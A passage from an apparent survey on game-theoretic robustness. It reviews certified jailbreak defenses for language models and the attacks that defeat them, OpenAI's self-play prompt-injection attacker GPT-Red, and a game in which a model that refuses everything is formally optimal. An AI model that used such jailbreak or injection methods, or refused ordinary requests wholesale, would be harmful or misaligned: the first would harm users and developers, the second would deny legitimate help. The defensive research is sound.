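The methods for image networks are hard to apply to language models. Most language models rely on attention, a mechanism that lets each part of a text affect how the model processes the other parts, and standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues know of no attention-based network with certified radii comparable to those of the usual image networks. Adding Gaussian noise to words makes no sense, so defenses for language models randomize the text in other ways. These defenses target jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a harmful answer that the model would normally refuse.

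*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a defense that hides a random part of the user's prompt, records whether the model refuses, repeats this many times, and takes a majority vote. The attacker may replace up to R tokens (words or pieces of words) in the user's text but cannot change the template around it. The problem statement also mentions insertions and deletions, but the proof compares prompts of equal length. The proof therefore does not cover GCG, an attack that appends a string of nonsense, or a complete rewording of the request.

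The guarantee depends on ρ, the probability that a random selection misses every changed token. Cheng and colleagues prove that the vote is safe if the winning answer leads by more than 2 − 2ρ, but their theorem and algorithm use 1 − 2ρ instead. Suppose a prompt has ten tokens, and the model receives a random seven of them each time and always refuses. An attacker then replaces one token, and the model complies whenever it receives the new one. The new token appears in 70% of the selections, so the vote becomes 70 to 30 for compliance. Here ρ is 0.3, so the theorem requires a lead of only 0.4. The original lead was 1, so the algorithm certifies the prompt as safe even though this replacement flips the vote.

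When the model sees 70% of the tokens, Cheng and colleagues report an average certified radius of 14.6 tokens in their GCG tests. But the condition they prove cannot certify even one replacement at that setting, because it requires a lead of at least 1.4 and a lead cannot exceed 1. If the model sees 30% of the tokens, the condition can certify one replacement, provided the model refuses more than 80% of the time. At 10%, it can certify at most six, but the model scores 34.2% on a general knowledge test, about half its score when it sees nearly all the tokens. The defense may still be useful, since it cut GCG's success rate from 84.2% to 1.2%, but that result covers only one attack and is not a certificate.

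The defense in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (Lin, Niu and colleagues, 2026) scrambles several copies of a prompt, repairs each copy by paraphrasing or correcting it, and takes a majority vote on whether to refuse. The theorem covers only the vote: the majority will probably refuse if the model is likely enough to refuse each copy. With ten copies, the theorem guarantees a 95% chance of a majority refusal only if the model refuses each copy with a probability of at least 0.89. It does not establish which prompts meet this condition, so it does not guarantee protection against any particular set of attacks. When Lin and colleagues adapted a jailbreak called PAIR to their defense, the attack succeeded in 2% to 22% of cases, depending on the model.

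Erase-and-check, one of the defenses used for comparison, does have a definite attack set. In its simplest form, a safety filter checks the full prompt and every version made by erasing tokens from the end, one at a time, up to a fixed number. The system refuses if the filter flags any version. If the attacker has appended no more than that number of tokens to a harmful request, one of these versions is the original request. The system therefore catches such attacks at least as often as the filter catches the same harmful requests without a suffix.

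Checking so many versions also produces more false alarms. Erase-and-check lowered the language model Vicuna's accuracy on a test of following ordinary instructions from 38.1% to 19.3%. AutoDAN-Turbo, which combines several jailbreak strategies and need not add a suffix, still succeeded in 37% of attempts.

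## Estimating the bounds by searching for attacks and defenses

The image networks most robust to attack have no useful certificate, and neither do the language models that companies deploy. Developers instead estimate worst-case risk by searching for the most harmful attack they can find, training a defense against it, and often repeating the process many times. Each resulting number can support an upper or a lower bound, but not both, although it is easy to mistake for the minimax or maximin risk itself.

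### What a search can prove

Suppose a tester attacks f1 and finds a1, which gives a risk of 1/2. The worst-case risk of f1 is then at least 1/2, because it is the maximum over all attacks and a1 is one of them. If the tester keeps looking and finds nothing worse, they still know only that the worst-case risk is at least 1/2. It is actually 1, but the tester would need to find a2 to discover this.

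A failed search can support a statistical claim about the set of attacks it sampled from. When Meunier and colleagues tested mixtures of classifiers on two-dimensional data, they drew 1,000 random points within the attacker's reach of each case and kept the most harmful one. If all 1,000 draws fail, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of the reachable points would succeed. In two dimensions, that probably means the search missed little. But an attacker needs only one successful point, and an image has thousands of color values, so the successful changes may be such a tiny share of the possible ones that random draws would almost never find them.

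The same reasoning applies in reverse to a search for defenses. If a developer trains a classifier against a fixed attack and gets the risk down to 0.2, that attack cannot guarantee a risk above 0.2. A better classifier may still exist, even if training stops improving at that point.

| Result of the search | What it proves |
|---|---|
| An attack raises the risk of f to r | The worst-case risk of f is at least r |
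| No attack tried raises the risk of f above r | Nothing about the worst-case risk of f |
| A classifier holds the risk under a to r | Attack a cannot guarantee more than r |
| No classifier tried gets the risk under a below r | Nothing about what a can guarantee |

To set an upper bound on the value of a game, the analyst needs a defense and a number that no attack on it can exceed, while a lower bound requires an attack and a number that no defense against it can get below.

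### The double oracle method

If the searches for attacks and for defenses are both exact, they bound the value of the game from both sides. In 2003 McMahan, Gordon and Blum, in *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary*, used this fact to plan a robot's route past hidden sensors. Their double oracle method needs a procedure for each player, called an oracle, that finds the best response to any strategy of the opponent. Applied to classifiers, it works as follows:

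1. Pick a few classifiers and a few attacks, and solve the small game between them, allowing mixed strategies.
2. Among all attacks, find the best response to the defender's mixture. Its risk is an upper bound on the value of the full game.
3. Among all classifiers, find the best response to the attacker's mixture. Its risk is a lower bound.
4. Add both responses to the small game and solve it again. Stop when the two bounds meet or are close enough.

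The upper bound holds because the defender could deploy its mixture from the small game and keep the risk at or below the value found in step 2. The lower bound holds because the attacker could commit to its own mixture from that game and keep the risk at or above the value found in step 3.

In the two-classifier game, the method starts with only f1 and a0. Both classifiers do equally well against a0, so the defender keeps f1 in round 1.

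| Round | Small game | Its solution | Attacker's best response | Defender's best response | Bounds on the value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | f1; a0 | f1 against a0 | a2, risk 1 | f1, risk 1/4 | 1/4 to 1 |
| 2 | f1; a0, a2 | f1 against a2 | a2, risk 1 | f2, risk 1/2 | 1/2 to 1 |
| 3 | f1, f2; a0, a2 | f2 against a2 | a1, risk 1 | f2, risk 1/2 | 1/2 to 1 |
| 4 | f1, f2; a0, a1, a2 | Even mix of f1 and f2 against even mix of a1 and a2 | a1 or a2, risk 3/4 | f1 or f2, risk 3/4 | 3/4 to 3/4 |

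The bounds meet at 3/4, the value found earlier by hand. This game is so small that the method used every strategy. If it had started from f1 and a1, it would have finished in three rounds without using a0.

If there are finitely many strategies, the method finishes because every round except the last adds at least one strategy to the small game. When both best responses are already in the small game, neither player can improve on that game's solution, so both bounds equal the small game's value.

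The double oracle method can be much faster in larger games. On one of McMahan and colleagues' maps, which had 135 by 113 cells and 92 possible sensor placements, it found the solution in 30 rounds and 18 seconds. A standard solver working on the whole game took 8,713 seconds, partly because it ran low on memory. On a smaller map with 328 placements, the double oracle method took 8 seconds and the standard solver took 104.

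The method saves time when good play requires few strategies. *Online Double Oracle* (Dinh, Yang and colleagues, 2021) shows that if one player has far fewer strategies than the other and the equilibrium is unique, neither player mixes more strategies at equilibrium than the smaller set contains. In such a game, if the defender has ten networks, the attacker's optimal mixture contains at most ten attacks, however many are possible.

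But the method may add many useless strategies before it finds those ten. Zhang and Sandholm (2024), in *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games*, prove that it can take exponentially long in two classes of games with several moves. The proof for one class holds no matter how the method chooses between equally good responses, while the proof for the other assumes that it always makes the least helpful choice.

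*Double Oracle Algorithm for Computing Equilibria in Continuous Games* (Adam, Horčík and colleagues, 2020) extends the method to infinitely many strategies. If the strategy sets are compact and the payoff is continuous, the gap between the bounds falls below any positive tolerance after finitely many rounds. The error rate is not continuous, so the theorem does not guarantee this for classifiers. However, the bounds are valid without continuity, even if the analyst stops early.

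The gap can also widen from one round to the next, even in a finite game. Since each round's bounds are valid on their own, the analyst can keep the lowest upper bound and the highest lower bound found so far. The defender should deploy the mixture that gave the lowest upper bound, which may not be the latest one.

### When a best response falls short

All of this depends on exact best responses, which are usually impossible to compute for neural networks. Suppose the attack search cannot find a2, as in the earlier case of the analyst who overlooks it. If the method starts from f1 and a1, it stops in the first round with both bounds at 1/2, although the true value is 3/4.

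A weak search for defenses causes the opposite mistake. Suppose the defender's search cannot find f2, and the method starts from f1 and a2. The attacker's best response to f1 is a2, with a risk of 1. The defender's search finds nothing better than f1 against a2, so the estimated lower bound is also 1. The two bounds are equal again, and the analyst wrongly concludes that the attacker can make any defense fail every time.

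A failed search for attacks lowers the reported upper bound, and a failed search for defenses raises the reported lower bound. Either failure makes the gap between the bounds look smaller than it is, so a small reported gap is not evidence that the searches worked.

If the analyst knows how far the searches can fall short, correcting the bounds is easy. Suppose the attack search always comes within ε of the highest risk, and the defense search within ε of the lowest. Then

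reported lower bound − ε ≤ value of the game ≤ reported upper bound + ε

Dinh and colleagues prove that with such searches the double oracle method ends within ε of an equilibrium, meaning neither player could gain more than ε by switching strategies. In the example without a2, the defender's search was exact but the attack search fell short by 1/2. Correcting the upper bound gives a range from 1/2 to 1, which contains the true value but is no narrower than the range from maximin to minimax risk before either player randomized.

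More rounds do not reduce this kind of error. In Meunier and colleagues' algorithm for learning a mixture, adding rounds shrinks the error from running finitely many rounds toward zero, but the 2δ error from imperfect attacks remains.

For a large network, ε is usually unknown, because measuring the shortfall requires knowing the maximum. A certificate can give a useful upper bound on ε if the certificate is reasonably tight.

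For some simple poker opponents, it is possible to calculate the most that anyone could win. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, trained a program to win as much as possible from a fixed opponent, using reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and a search through possible moves. They tested it on three of these simple opponents. They also tested an older method, local best response, which looks a short way ahead and relies on a rule of thumb written for poker.

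| Opponent | Share of the maximum found by the trained program | Share found by local best response |
|---|---|---|
| Always folds | 100% | 99.7% |
| Always calls | 69% | 99.1% |
| Plays at random | 98.9% | 64.6% |

Each method comes close to the maximum against two opponents and falls about a third short against the other. A tester using only one method could not tell whether its result was close to the maximum or well short of it. The older method does well against the opponent that always calls because its rule of thumb happens to assume that behavior.

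The higher of the two results is at least 98.9% of the maximum every time. Taking the higher result is always valid because each attack gives a lower bound on the opponent's worst case, and the highest of several lower bounds is also a lower bound. This is a good reason to run attacks that work in different ways.

Timbers and colleagues also argue that the effort needed to find an attack is itself informative. A strong chess program that loses to one clever line of play has the same worst case as a program that always resigns, but it is clearly the better player. A long failed search can therefore be evidence that attacks are hard to find, though it doesn't bound the harm they could do.

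### Eighty rounds of attack and retraining

Hamm and Mehra ran into these problems with neural networks in 2017. They used attacks that are simple by current standards, but they published the risk for many pairs of attack and defense, which makes the errors easy to see.

Their basic attack on the MNIST digits was the one-step pixel shift described earlier, with a limit of 0.3 instead of 0.2. It raised the risk of an undefended network from 0.026 to 0.983.

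As at the lower limit, retraining helped only against the known attack. It cut the risk under that attack to 0.015, but a new attack computed against the retrained network raised the risk to 0.892. Retraining on the second attack cut the risk under that attack to 0.017, but the risk under the first attack rose back to 0.841, much as a defender who switches from f1 to f2 becomes vulnerable to a1 again.

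Hamm and Mehra continued for 80 rounds. They also trained a "minimax defense", the last row below, with a different method.

| Network | No attack | Attack from round 1 | Attack from round 2 | Attack from round 80 | Attack computed for this network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.026 | 0.983 | 0.566 | 0.087 | 0.983 |
| Retrained once | 0.010 | 0.015 | 0.892 | 0.080 | 0.892 |
| Retrained twice | 0.010 | 0.841 | 0.017 | 0.058 | 0.764 |
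| Retrained 80 times | 0.007 | 0.352 | 0.117 | 0.021 | 0.043 |
| Minimax defense | 0.008 | 0.062 | 0.144 | 0.045 | 0.036 |

After 80 rounds, the network had a risk of 0.043 under the attack computed for it, but 0.352 under the oldest attack in the table, which targeted a different network. A best response does at least as much harm as any other attack within the same limit, so even without knowing the maximum possible risk, we can tell that the attack computed for this network was far from a best response.

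The minimax defense anticipates how the attack will change. Ordinary retraining treats the attacked images as fixed, but whenever the defender adjusts the network, the attacker's best step changes too. Taking this into account leads to an extra term in the training objective:

risk under the current attack + (ε/2) × average squared gradient of the loss at the attacked images

Here ε is the attacker's limit, and the gradient measures how fast the loss rises as the image changes. The extra term penalizes networks whose loss could rise sharply after a small further change to the image.

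This defense kept the risk at or below 0.144 across the gradient attacks that Hamm and Mehra tried. The same training without the extra term did slightly better at this limit, with a highest risk of 0.130, but worse at limits of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. In a later comparison of attacks, they list 0.144 as the risk under the attack computed for the minimax defense, but their earlier results show a risk of only 0.036 under that attack and 0.144 under the attack from round 2.

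They then tried a different kind of attacker, a small neural network that takes an image and its correct label and produces an altered image. They trained a separate attack network against each defense, still allowing no pixel to change by more than 0.3. The attack network for the minimax defense reached a risk of 1.000. With a limit of 0.1, it reached 0.498, while the gradient attacks had reached only 0.025.

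Successive tests of one unchanged defense showed that its worst-case risk was at least 0.036, then at least 0.144, and finally 1. The earlier measurements were valid lower bounds, but it would have been wrong to treat 0.144 as an upper bound on the risk that any attacker with this limit could cause.

Training against the attack network helped on MNIST. The new defense had a risk of 0.018 when Hamm and Mehra trained a fresh attack network against it, and 0.116 under the one-step gradient attack. But on CIFAR-10, this training gave almost no protection against gradient attacks. With a limit of 0.05, the risk was 0.239 under the attack network and 0.731 under the gradient attack, close to the undefended network's 0.766. Neither attack was reliably stronger, so testing with only one could have been badly misleading on at least one of the datasets.

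Hamm and Mehra suggest training against whichever kind of attack is currently the most harmful, but they left this for future work because of the computation it requires.

### Training an attacker and defenders together

Tests of language models have run into the same problem. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) tested 12 language-model defenses with adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defense they face. For most of the defenses, the attack success rate rose from near zero in the original evaluations to above 90%.

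Developers can respond by building a stronger attacker of their own. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, July 2026) describes a language model that OpenAI trained to attack its other models. This attacker mainly looks for prompt injections, which are instructions that someone plants in material a model reads, such as a web page or an email, to make the model disobey its user or developer.

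The attack set typically limits the attacker to changing one piece of outside content, such as a single search result, or a few unprotected files. The attacker can query the defender a limited number of times, and sometimes sees everything the defender did in response.

OpenAI trained GPT-Red through self-play, in which an attacker and several defenders learn at the same time. Each round has five steps:

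1. The training system draws a task and a defender, gives the attacker a goal, and chooses where the attack will enter.
2. The attacker drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, studies the result and revises the draft.
3. Automatic checks reject any attack that breaks the rules, for example by changing something that a real outsider could not reach. A rejected attack earns nothing.
4. If the attack is valid, the defender carries out the task with the attack in place. The attacker earns a reward for achieving its goal, and the defender for resisting and completing the task.
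5. Reinforcement learning adjusts both models to make rewarded behavior more likely.

The game is only approximately zero-sum, because a defender can resist the attack and still fail at its task.

In self-play, as in Hamm and Mehra's 80 rounds, each side keeps adapting to the other. They differ mainly in the variety of opponents. In early runs with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks, but with many defenders it had to look for each one's particular weaknesses. When Wallace and colleagues trained an attacker against nine fixed defenders, attacks that worked on one did not always work on the others.

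The attacker and defender also showed less sign of cycling through the same strategies. In one self-play run, later versions of the attacker did better against almost every version of the defender, including early ones. When Wallace and colleagues trained only the attacker, it did well against the defender it had trained against but worse against others.

The group of defenders has a similar role to the growing list of classifiers in the double oracle method. But self-play does not solve the game between the models or compute exact best responses. It can produce strong attacks and defenses without giving an upper bound on any player's risk.

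Training the final version of GPT-Red took roughly as much computing power as the reinforcement learning for OpenAI's recent GPT-5 models. GPT-Red started from GPT-5.5 and was trained against earlier models, including GPT-5.5. OpenAI describes GPT-Red as internal-only, so outside researchers cannot repeat its searches.

In one comparison, GPT-Red and an ordinary copy of GPT-5.5 each tried to make a coding agent leak data in ten scenarios that GPT-Red had not trained on. They made similar progress on the easier scenarios, but then GPT-5.5 stalled while GPT-Red kept finding successful attacks. A tester who had only GPT-5.5 might have concluded that the remaining scenarios were safe.

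### What the GPT-5.6 results measure

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, its newest model at the time, and then tested the result in several ways.

| Test of GPT-5.6 | Source of the attacks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Automated exercise | GPT-Red, adapting its attacks to GPT-5.6 in the setting of a 2025 public competition | Attack success below 4% |
| Held-out attacks, datasets and domain | Strong attacks and kinds of tasks left out of GPT-5.6's robustness training | Defender success from just over 50% to 89% |
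| Replayed human attacks | Attacks that people wrote for the 2025 competition | No successes, after correction of one grading error |

GPT-5.6 looks almost secure in the exercise but failed nearly half the time on the hardest held-out set. These results are compatible because the test sets differ so much. For one held-out set, Wallace and colleagues ranked GPT-Red's attacks by how often they succeeded against a defender. They trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half, so the test contained only attacks already known to be effective. Other sets came from datasets they had left out of training, and one covered an entire domain left out of training, coding tasks in which the model works with files and tools.

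Some of the failures may not be successful attacks. Wallace and colleagues note that ambiguous tasks and errors in labels or grading sometimes make a perfect score impossible. Even so, a developer who reported only the automated exercise would report much better results than one who reported only the hardest set. Each number depends on its own mix of tasks and attacks, so neither measures the risk of GPT-5.6 in general.

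The figure of under 4% is also an average over attempts, so an attacker who can keep trying may do better. But the exercise left out the safeguards that OpenAI places around the model, so it gives a lower bound for the model alone in that setting. The risk for the complete system could be lower.

The replayed human attacks are the weakest evidence of robustness. People wrote them for other models before GPT-5.6 existed and could not revise the ones that failed against it. Similarly, Hamm and Mehra's first retrained network had a low risk of 0.015 against an old attack but failed against a new one.

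A bigger concern is that GPT-Red both supplied the training attacks and ran the automated exercise. The minimax defense on MNIST also looked strong against the kind of attack it had trained on, but failed completely against the attack network. The results don't show that GPT-5.6 has a similar weakness, but a low success rate for GPT-Red is poor evidence that it doesn't. GPT-Red did find more successful attacks than human testers when both attacked an older model, GPT-5.1, in the competition's scenarios. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red misses.

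Better evidence would come from attackers that OpenAI did not use in training and that can adapt to GPT-5.6. In the model's system card, OpenAI says that expert humans and external testers looked for gaps. It also says that it used more than 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, which work on many harmful requests, and that automated testing will continue after release. Continued testing makes sense because a new attack can raise the known lower bound, while a search that finds no attack does not establish an upper bound, however long it runs.

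## When the attacker's gain is not the defender's loss

The bounds so far assume a zero-sum game, but few real attackers want to raise the defender's risk for its own sake. A spammer, for example, cares about the classifier's mistakes only because they help get people to read an advertisement.

The minimax risk is still an upper bound against such attackers because it covers every attack in the attack set, whatever the attacker's motive. The maximin risk is less useful because an attacker with other aims may have no reason to play the maximin attack.

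In the two-classifier game with randomization, the value of 3/4 depends on false alarms, which don't benefit a spammer who only wants spam to get through. If altering harmless cases takes any effort, the spammer moves only the harmful points to 0, and the risk is 1/2.

### Deterring an attacker

The minimax bound can be far too pessimistic when the attacker risks a loss by attacking. Suppose each case comes from someone who can either attack or refrain. An attacker gains 1 if the defender misses the attack and loses 3 if the defender inspects the case, which always reveals the attack. Someone who refrains gains nothing. The defender loses 1 for each missed attack and 0.2 for each inspection.

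If the defender inspects a random share p of cases, an attack earns on average

(1 − p) × 1 − p × 3 = 1 − 4p

The attacker is therefore indifferent between attacking and refraining when p is 1/4.

| Share of cases inspected | Attacker's average gain from attacking | Defender's loss if the attacker refrains | Defender's loss if the attacker attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 25% | 0 | 0.05 | 0.80 |
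| 26% | −0.04 | 0.052 | 0.792 |
| 100% | −3 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

A defender who assumes nothing about the attacker's aims should inspect every case, which guarantees the minimax loss of 0.20. A defender who trusts the numbers above can inspect 26% of cases and lose only 0.052, because the attacker no longer gains by attacking. But if the attacker attacks anyway, out of spite or because the penalty for getting caught is smaller than the defender thought, the loss is 0.792.

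### Committing first and breaking ties

The defender gets the low loss only by committing to an inspection rate that the attacker can see. If neither player sees the other's choice, in equilibrium the defender inspects a quarter of cases and the attacker attacks a fifth of the time. Each inspection then prevents an average loss of 0.2 but also adds a loss of 0.2, so the defender's total loss is 0.20, no better than inspecting everything.

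Announcing the probabilities cuts the defender's loss by about three quarters here, whereas it would make no difference in a zero-sum game with mixed strategies. Von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, prove that in two-player games a leader who can commit to a mixed strategy does at least as well as in the equilibria of the simultaneous game. Most of their conclusions fail with three or more players.

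The leader's result can depend on what the follower does when several responses are equally good. This gives two bounds:

optimistic bound = min over defenses of [ lowest loss among the attacker's best responses ]

pessimistic bound = min over defenses of [ highest loss among the attacker's best responses ]

The attacker's best responses are only some of the attacks in the attack set, so

optimistic bound ≤ pessimistic bound ≤ minimax loss

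At an inspection rate of exactly 25%, the attacker is indifferent, and the defender loses 0.05 under the optimistic assumption and 0.80 under the pessimistic one. The defender can nearly close this gap by inspecting slightly more often, because the attacker then strictly prefers to refrain. The loss is 0.052 at a rate of 26% and 0.0502 at 25.1%. The pessimistic bound is therefore also 0.05, although no inspection rate achieves it. This is the usual justification for assuming that the attacker breaks ties in the defender's favor.

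A small adjustment doesn't always help. Suppose the spammer from before, who wants only to get spam through, can also alter harmless points without penalty. Once the harmful points are at 0, the spammer doesn't care what happens to the harmless ones, and no mixture of the two classifiers changes that. The defender's risk is 1/2 if the spammer leaves the harmless points alone and 3/4 if the spammer uses them to do as much damage as possible to an even mixture, so the optimistic and pessimistic bounds still differ.

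A tie that persists under small changes to the defender's strategy depends on a coincidence in the payoffs. *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2004) shows that the leader's possible equilibrium payoffs form an interval, which shrinks to a single number in generic games, roughly those without such coincidences. But an attacker could plausibly be indifferent to false alarms, which is one such coincidence, so a defender who relies on the optimistic bound should check whether a small change in strategy would break the tie.

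### Weighing reward against detection

Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, develop a fuller model of an attacker who wants to profit without getting caught. A share p of the people using a system are attackers and the rest are normal users. The defender sees what each person does and decides whether to flag them. Each possible action has a reward for the attacker, who keeps it even after a flag, but a flag costs the attacker d:

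attacker's payoff = reward − (d if the classifier flags the action)

The defender loses whatever the attacker gains, and also pays m for each false alarm. Per attacker, this comes to

defender's loss = attacker's payoff + m × (1 − p)/p × share of normal users flagged

The model suits malicious apps, which make money until the app store removes them and then lose their future income. Dritsoula and colleagues point out that it does not suit spam filters, because a blocked message earns the spammer nothing.

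In equilibrium, the defender needs only classifiers that flag every action whose reward reaches some threshold. With n possible actions, there are 2ⁿ classifiers, but at most n + 1 have this form. The defender draws the threshold at random, usually from a range up to the highest reward. Within that range, the probability of each threshold is the increase in reward from the next lower level, divided by d. The attacker imitates normal users, but only among high-reward actions.

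In one of their examples, a person can access a target up to 100 times. Normal users do so 20 times on average, and an attacker earns 1 per access. One person in five is an attacker, d is 120 and m is 140. By their formulas, the defender never flags anyone with 23 accesses or fewer, and each access beyond 23 raises the chance of a flag by 1/120. Each extra access therefore adds 120 × 1/120 = 1 to the attacker's expected penalty, which cancels the 1 it earns, so the attacker's average payoff is 23 for any number of accesses from 23 to 100.

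The attacker's probabilities keep the defender indifferent too. Attackers choose each number of accesses from 24 up about 4.7 times as often as normal users do. At that ratio, a defender who flags any one of these numbers gains as much from catching attackers as it loses through false alarms.

This defense is very effective because it reduces the average number of times attackers access the target from 100 to about 26. It does so even though it catches only about 2% of attackers and has an error rate of 19.9%, compared with 20% for a classifier that flags nobody.

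This benefit would not show up in a zero-sum game over the error rate. In that game, attackers could imitate normal users exactly, the minimax risk would be 20%, and the defender could do no better than flag nobody. The example supports Dritsoula and colleagues' complaint that worst-case models are "overly pessimistic" and lead to poor defenses.

However, their game is equivalent to a zero-sum game. The attacker's payoff and the defender's loss differ only by the cost of false alarms, which the attacker's actions don't affect. An attacker trying to maximize the defender's loss would therefore choose the same actions as one trying to maximize its own payoff. The equilibrium defense is also the minimax defense, and in the example it caps the defender's loss at about 25.5 per attacker. Dritsoula and colleagues consider this cap an advantage because it holds even against an automated script that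 isn't designed to play well. Their objection applies to worst-case analyses that use the wrong payoffs.

### What the defender has to know

The usual objection to models like this is that defenders rarely know what attackers want. Dritsoula and colleagues assume that both players know every payoff and probability in the game. If the attacker's penalty for being flagged is actually 60 instead of 120, each access beyond 23 earns the attacker 1 but adds only half as much to the expected penalty. The attacker therefore makes all 100 accesses, far more than the predicted 26 or so. The cap on the defender's loss still holds, provided that catching an attacker really is worth 120 to the defender.

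The cap fails if the defender's losses are specified incorrectly. Suppose each access earns the attacker 1 but causes the defender a loss of 2. Dritsoula and colleagues note that this leaves the equilibrium strategies unchanged. The defender's equilibrium loss is about 51, but the attacker is still indifferent between 23 accesses and 100, and the defender loses about 126 if the attacker makes 100. The equilibrium defense is no longer the minimax defense. A defender who can commit first could break the tie by increasing the chance of a flag by slightly more than 1/120 per access, so that attackers prefer exactly 23.

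Attackers may also differ from one another. In the inspection example, suppose that some lose only 1 when caught, perhaps because they can immediately open a new account. An attack earns them 1 − 2p on average, so deterring them requires inspecting more than half of all cases. The defender has two sensible options:

- Inspect just over half of cases and deter everyone, for a loss of about 0.10.
- Inspect just over a quarter and accept attacks from the second group, for a loss of about 0.05 plus 0.75 times that group's share.

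Deterring everyone gives the defender a lower loss if the second group makes up more than one fifteenth of potential attackers. A defender who doesn't know the share, but knows that every caught attacker loses at least 1, can still deter everyone. Doing so halves the loss from the minimax value of 0.20 to 0.10.

The two calculations correspond to two established ways of handling uncertainty about an attacker's type, meaning the attacker's full set of payoffs. One assigns probabilities to the possible types, and the other sets limits on the payoffs. In *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract*, Gan, Guo and colleagues (2019) observe that both approaches give weaker defenses than exact knowledge of the type would, but attackers cannot manipulate them because neither relies on new information from the attacker. A more ambitious defender works out the attacker's payoffs by trying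 several defenses and watching how the attacker responds.

### Attackers who feign their preferences

A learning defender is vulnerable to an attacker who responds dishonestly. Gan and colleagues give an example with one guard and two targets, A and B. The defender loses 1 if an attack on either target succeeds. The attacker gains 3 from a successful attack on A, 1 from a successful attack on B, and nothing from a failed attack.

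If the attacker responds honestly, the defender learns to guard A three quarters of the time and B one quarter. Attacking either target then earns the attacker 3/4 on average. The attacker breaks the tie in the defender's favor and attacks A, so the defender loses 1/4.

Now suppose the attacker behaves as though both targets were worth 1. The defender learns to guard each target half the time. The attacker attacks A, which is consistent with the pretense, and earns 3 × 1/2 = 3/2, twice as much as before. The defender's loss doubles to 1/2.

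The attacker has made the game look zero-sum by pretending to value the targets equally, and the defender has responded with the minimax strategy. Gan and colleagues call it the maximin strategy because they count payoffs instead of losses. They prove that in security games of this kind, an attacker who can feign any type always has an optimal lie that leads the defender to play this strategy. If the strategy guards every target some of the time but none all of the time, every optimal lie has this effect. The defender could have computed the strategy without learning anything about the attacker.

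This is because the defender never accepts an expected loss above the minimax loss. In the example, guarding each target half the time guarantees a loss of at most 1/2, so whatever the defender learns, it will spend at least half its time guarding the target it expects the attacker to hit. The even split gives both targets this minimum protection. The attacker can then hit the more valuable target while it is guarded as lightly as any deception could make it. Deception can eliminate all of the defender's expected gain from learning, but it cannot raise the loss above the minimax level.

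The proof assumes that the attacker keeps up the pretense indefinitely and that nothing during the learning phase matters. An attacker who dropped the pretense might do better for a while but would reveal the lie.

Defenders can counter this deception by not assuming that the learned type is the true one. Gan and colleagues let the defender commit to a policy that assigns a defense to each type the attacker might appear to have. For example, when the attacker seems to value the targets equally, the defender could guard A 50% of the time and B 49% of the time. To keep appearing to value them equally, the attacker has to attack B and gets 0.51, less than the 0.75 it would get by behaving honestly.

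Gan and colleagues illustrate the idea by lowering the probability of guarding B by one percentage point, whatever the defender learns. This removes the incentive for that lie. However, an honest attacker would then face a guard at A 75% of the time and at B 24% of the time, and would switch to B, raising the defender's loss to 0.76. The defender does better by lowering the probability only when the attacker seems to value both targets equally. The honest attacker then attacks A as before, and the defender's loss returns to 0.25.

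Worst-case loss is a poor way to compare such policies because some attackers' aims really are opposed to the defender's, and no policy can beat the minimax loss against them. Gan and colleagues instead shift all payoffs so that none is negative, then divide the defender's payoff against each type by what it would have been if that attacker were honest. They score each policy by its lowest ratio. For security games with a finite list of types, they give an efficient algorithm that finds the best policy, and under that policy no attacker gains by lying. If the list is infinite or unknown, they suggest randomizing which option the defender steers the attacker toward when the attacker is indifferent, which makes the result of a lie less predictable.

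In simulations, ignoring deception reduced the defender's payoff only slightly when Gan and colleagues generated the possible attacker types at random. The loss was much larger when they added a type directly opposed to the defender, because the other types could then imitate it. In these games, the best policy did far better than ignoring deception, and sometimes gave the defender nearly the same payoff as against honest attackers. The loss from ignoring deception therefore depends on which types the defender considers possible, and a directly opposed attacker is usually one of the most plausible.

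### When refusing everything is optimal

Defenders can also choose the wrong payoff for themselves. *Reflections and Fragments* (La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) studies a game between an attacker and a language model that can answer or refuse each request. The model's payoff is −1 if a malicious conversation ends in harm and 0 otherwise, and the attacker's payoff is its negative. If a conversation in which the model refuses every request never causes harm, a model that always refuses gets 0 against every attacker, which is the highest possible payoff. Refusing everything is therefore a minimax strategy, and it forms an equilibrium with any attack.

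The always-refusing model is the opposite of f0, the classifier that flags nothing. It is useless to anyone with a harmless request, but the payoff doesn't include harmless requests. Similarly, if false alarms carry no penalty in Dritsoula and colleagues' game, the defender can flag everyone.

One way to avoid this is to put both goals into the payoff, as Dritsoula and colleagues do with the cost m. OpenAI's self-play training likewise rewarded defenders both for completing their tasks and for resisting attacks. The designer then has to decide how many harmless requests the defender may refuse to prevent one attack.

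La Malfa and colleagues make safety a condition instead. They consider only defenses that never allow harm, whatever the attacker does, and choose among them by

max over safe defenses of [ min over harmless users of expected helpfulness ]

Always refusing satisfies the condition but has a helpfulness of 0, so any safe defense that gives every harmless user some useful answers beats it.

Under several further assumptions, the best such defense keeps a running summary of the conversation that shows whether an answer could now lead to harm. It refuses if so, and otherwise gives the most helpful answer. The proof requires that helpfulness add up turn by turn, and that whenever a harmless user reaches a point the summary marks as risky, some attacker could reach a point that looks the same to the defense and use any answer to cause harm. Every safe defense must then refuse at risky points, and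 none can be more helpful than this one elsewhere. The proof covers only defenses that use just the current request and the summary. A defense that had access to the entire conversation might be able to distinguish some harmless users from attackers.

The condition is also very strict. If every defense that answers anything carries some tiny risk of harm, only a defense that refuses everything satisfies the condition, and the original problem returns. A real developer would have to allow a small failure rate, and would again have to decide how much safety to give up for a given amount of helpfulness.

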